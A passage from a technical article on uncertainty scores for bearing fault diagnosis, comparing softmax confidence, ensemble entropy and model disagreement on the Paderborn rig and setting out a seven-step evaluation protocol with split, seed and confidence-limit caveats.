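Logistic regression, a single softmax model, gave the best result because it made fewer errors. Its confidence hardly helped, since the half of its diagnoses with the highest confidence was no more accurate than the full set. The ensemble's entropy was far better at separating its wrong diagnoses from its correct ones, but not well enough to make up for two weak tree models. Disagreement between the models was the weakest score overall, but it was informative in the half of the windows with the lowest entropy, where 63.7% of diagnoses were wrong when the models disagreed and 28.2% when they agreed.

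The split separates the training and test data by speed, but the same bearings probably appear in both, because the recordings at all three speeds seem to come from the same damaged parts. Despite this probable leakage, the test was hard enough to overturn the result of the random split.

Baddou, Dadda and Rzine (2026), in *Towards a Resilience-Oriented Framework for Fault Diagnosis Under Varying Operating Conditions*, distinguish three tests that are often called "variable conditions". Researchers may mix all conditions in training and test data, adapt the network with some data from the new condition, or give it no data from the new condition. Baddou and colleagues ran the third and strictest test on the Paderborn rig, using softmax confidence to decide which diagnoses to refer. Changes that shifted the signal's frequencies produced uncertain diagnoses, which the system referred, but changes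 in its amplitude produced confident errors.

This pattern does not always hold. Forest and Fink's network, which used motor currents from the same rig, had about 94% confidence but 15% accuracy after a change of speed. Each kind of change therefore needs its own test.

### A test protocol

A comparison of uncertainty scores that separates physical bearings, holds out whole faults and includes a well-tuned softmax network is hard to find in fault diagnosis. An engineer with access to several bearings per fault can run one:

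1. Assign each physical bearing, with all its recordings, to training, validation or test. If nobody recorded which bearing was which, Vieira and colleagues suggest splitting by sensor or, better, by whole machine.
2. Hold out each fault in turn, as in the earlier test of softmax confidence. In separate runs, hold out one speed or load at a time.
3. Fit the normalisation, temperature and threshold without the test bearings or the held-out fault.
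4. Train a single softmax network with the same architecture and tuning effort as the members of any ensemble. Set every method's threshold to the same false-alarm rate on validation data.
5. For each known condition, report the share of windows rejected. For each held-out fault, report the share accepted and the share labelled healthy. At a new speed or load, count wrong diagnoses accepted and right ones rejected.
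6. Repeat everything with different random seeds and different assignments of bearings, and report the spread.
7. Recalculate the share of real alarms for the plant's own fault rate.

The spread in step 6 can be larger than any difference between methods. Over 20 assignments of Paderborn bearings, the AUROC averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 17.8 points, so a single split could have made the network look useless or respectable. Changing the seed is not enough if the network is not retrained. Chen and Zeng used 100 seeds, but these changed only the calibration data and the choice of α, so the reported spread leaves out the variation from training.

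Step 1 also limits how strong a conclusion the test can support. If a system catches the fault on all five test bearings, the 95% upper confidence limit for the share of such bearings it would miss is still 45%, and cutting the five recordings into 10,000 windows doesn't lower it.
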